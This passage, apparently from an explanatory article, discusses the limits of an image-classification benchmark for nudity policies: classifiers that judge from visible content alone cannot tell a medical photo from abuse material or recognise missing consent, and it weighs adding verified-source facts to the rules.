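Better recognition can't supply context that isn't in the picture. The annotating models were told to answer "based ONLY on what you can see", and the human judges also had to rely on visible evidence, so the benchmark's official answers don't reflect outside context either. A classifier could score 100 and still be unable to tell a father's photograph for a doctor from the same photograph in an abuser's collection.

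This could also go wrong in the other direction with the 1850 daguerreotype of Delia, who was enslaved and forced to undress. The ten facts don't include consent, and a model that identified only a bare-chested Black woman in an old photograph might record the nudity as customary. The social media rule would then allow the picture.

The choice of rule does give the classifier some context. A hospital that selects the medical rule indicates where the picture will appear, and a parent who selects the family rule indicates roughly who will see it. The classifier still has no information about who posted the picture or why.

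Developers could add such facts to the list, since a rule can refer to "posted by a verified museum" as easily as to "nipples visible". Each added fact would need a source that is harder to fake than a hashtag. A verified account would be enough for a museum. A letter from the clinic could be enough for the father, but it would disclose a child's medical appointment to Google. The researchers studied only single pictures with written rules, not web pages or conversations.
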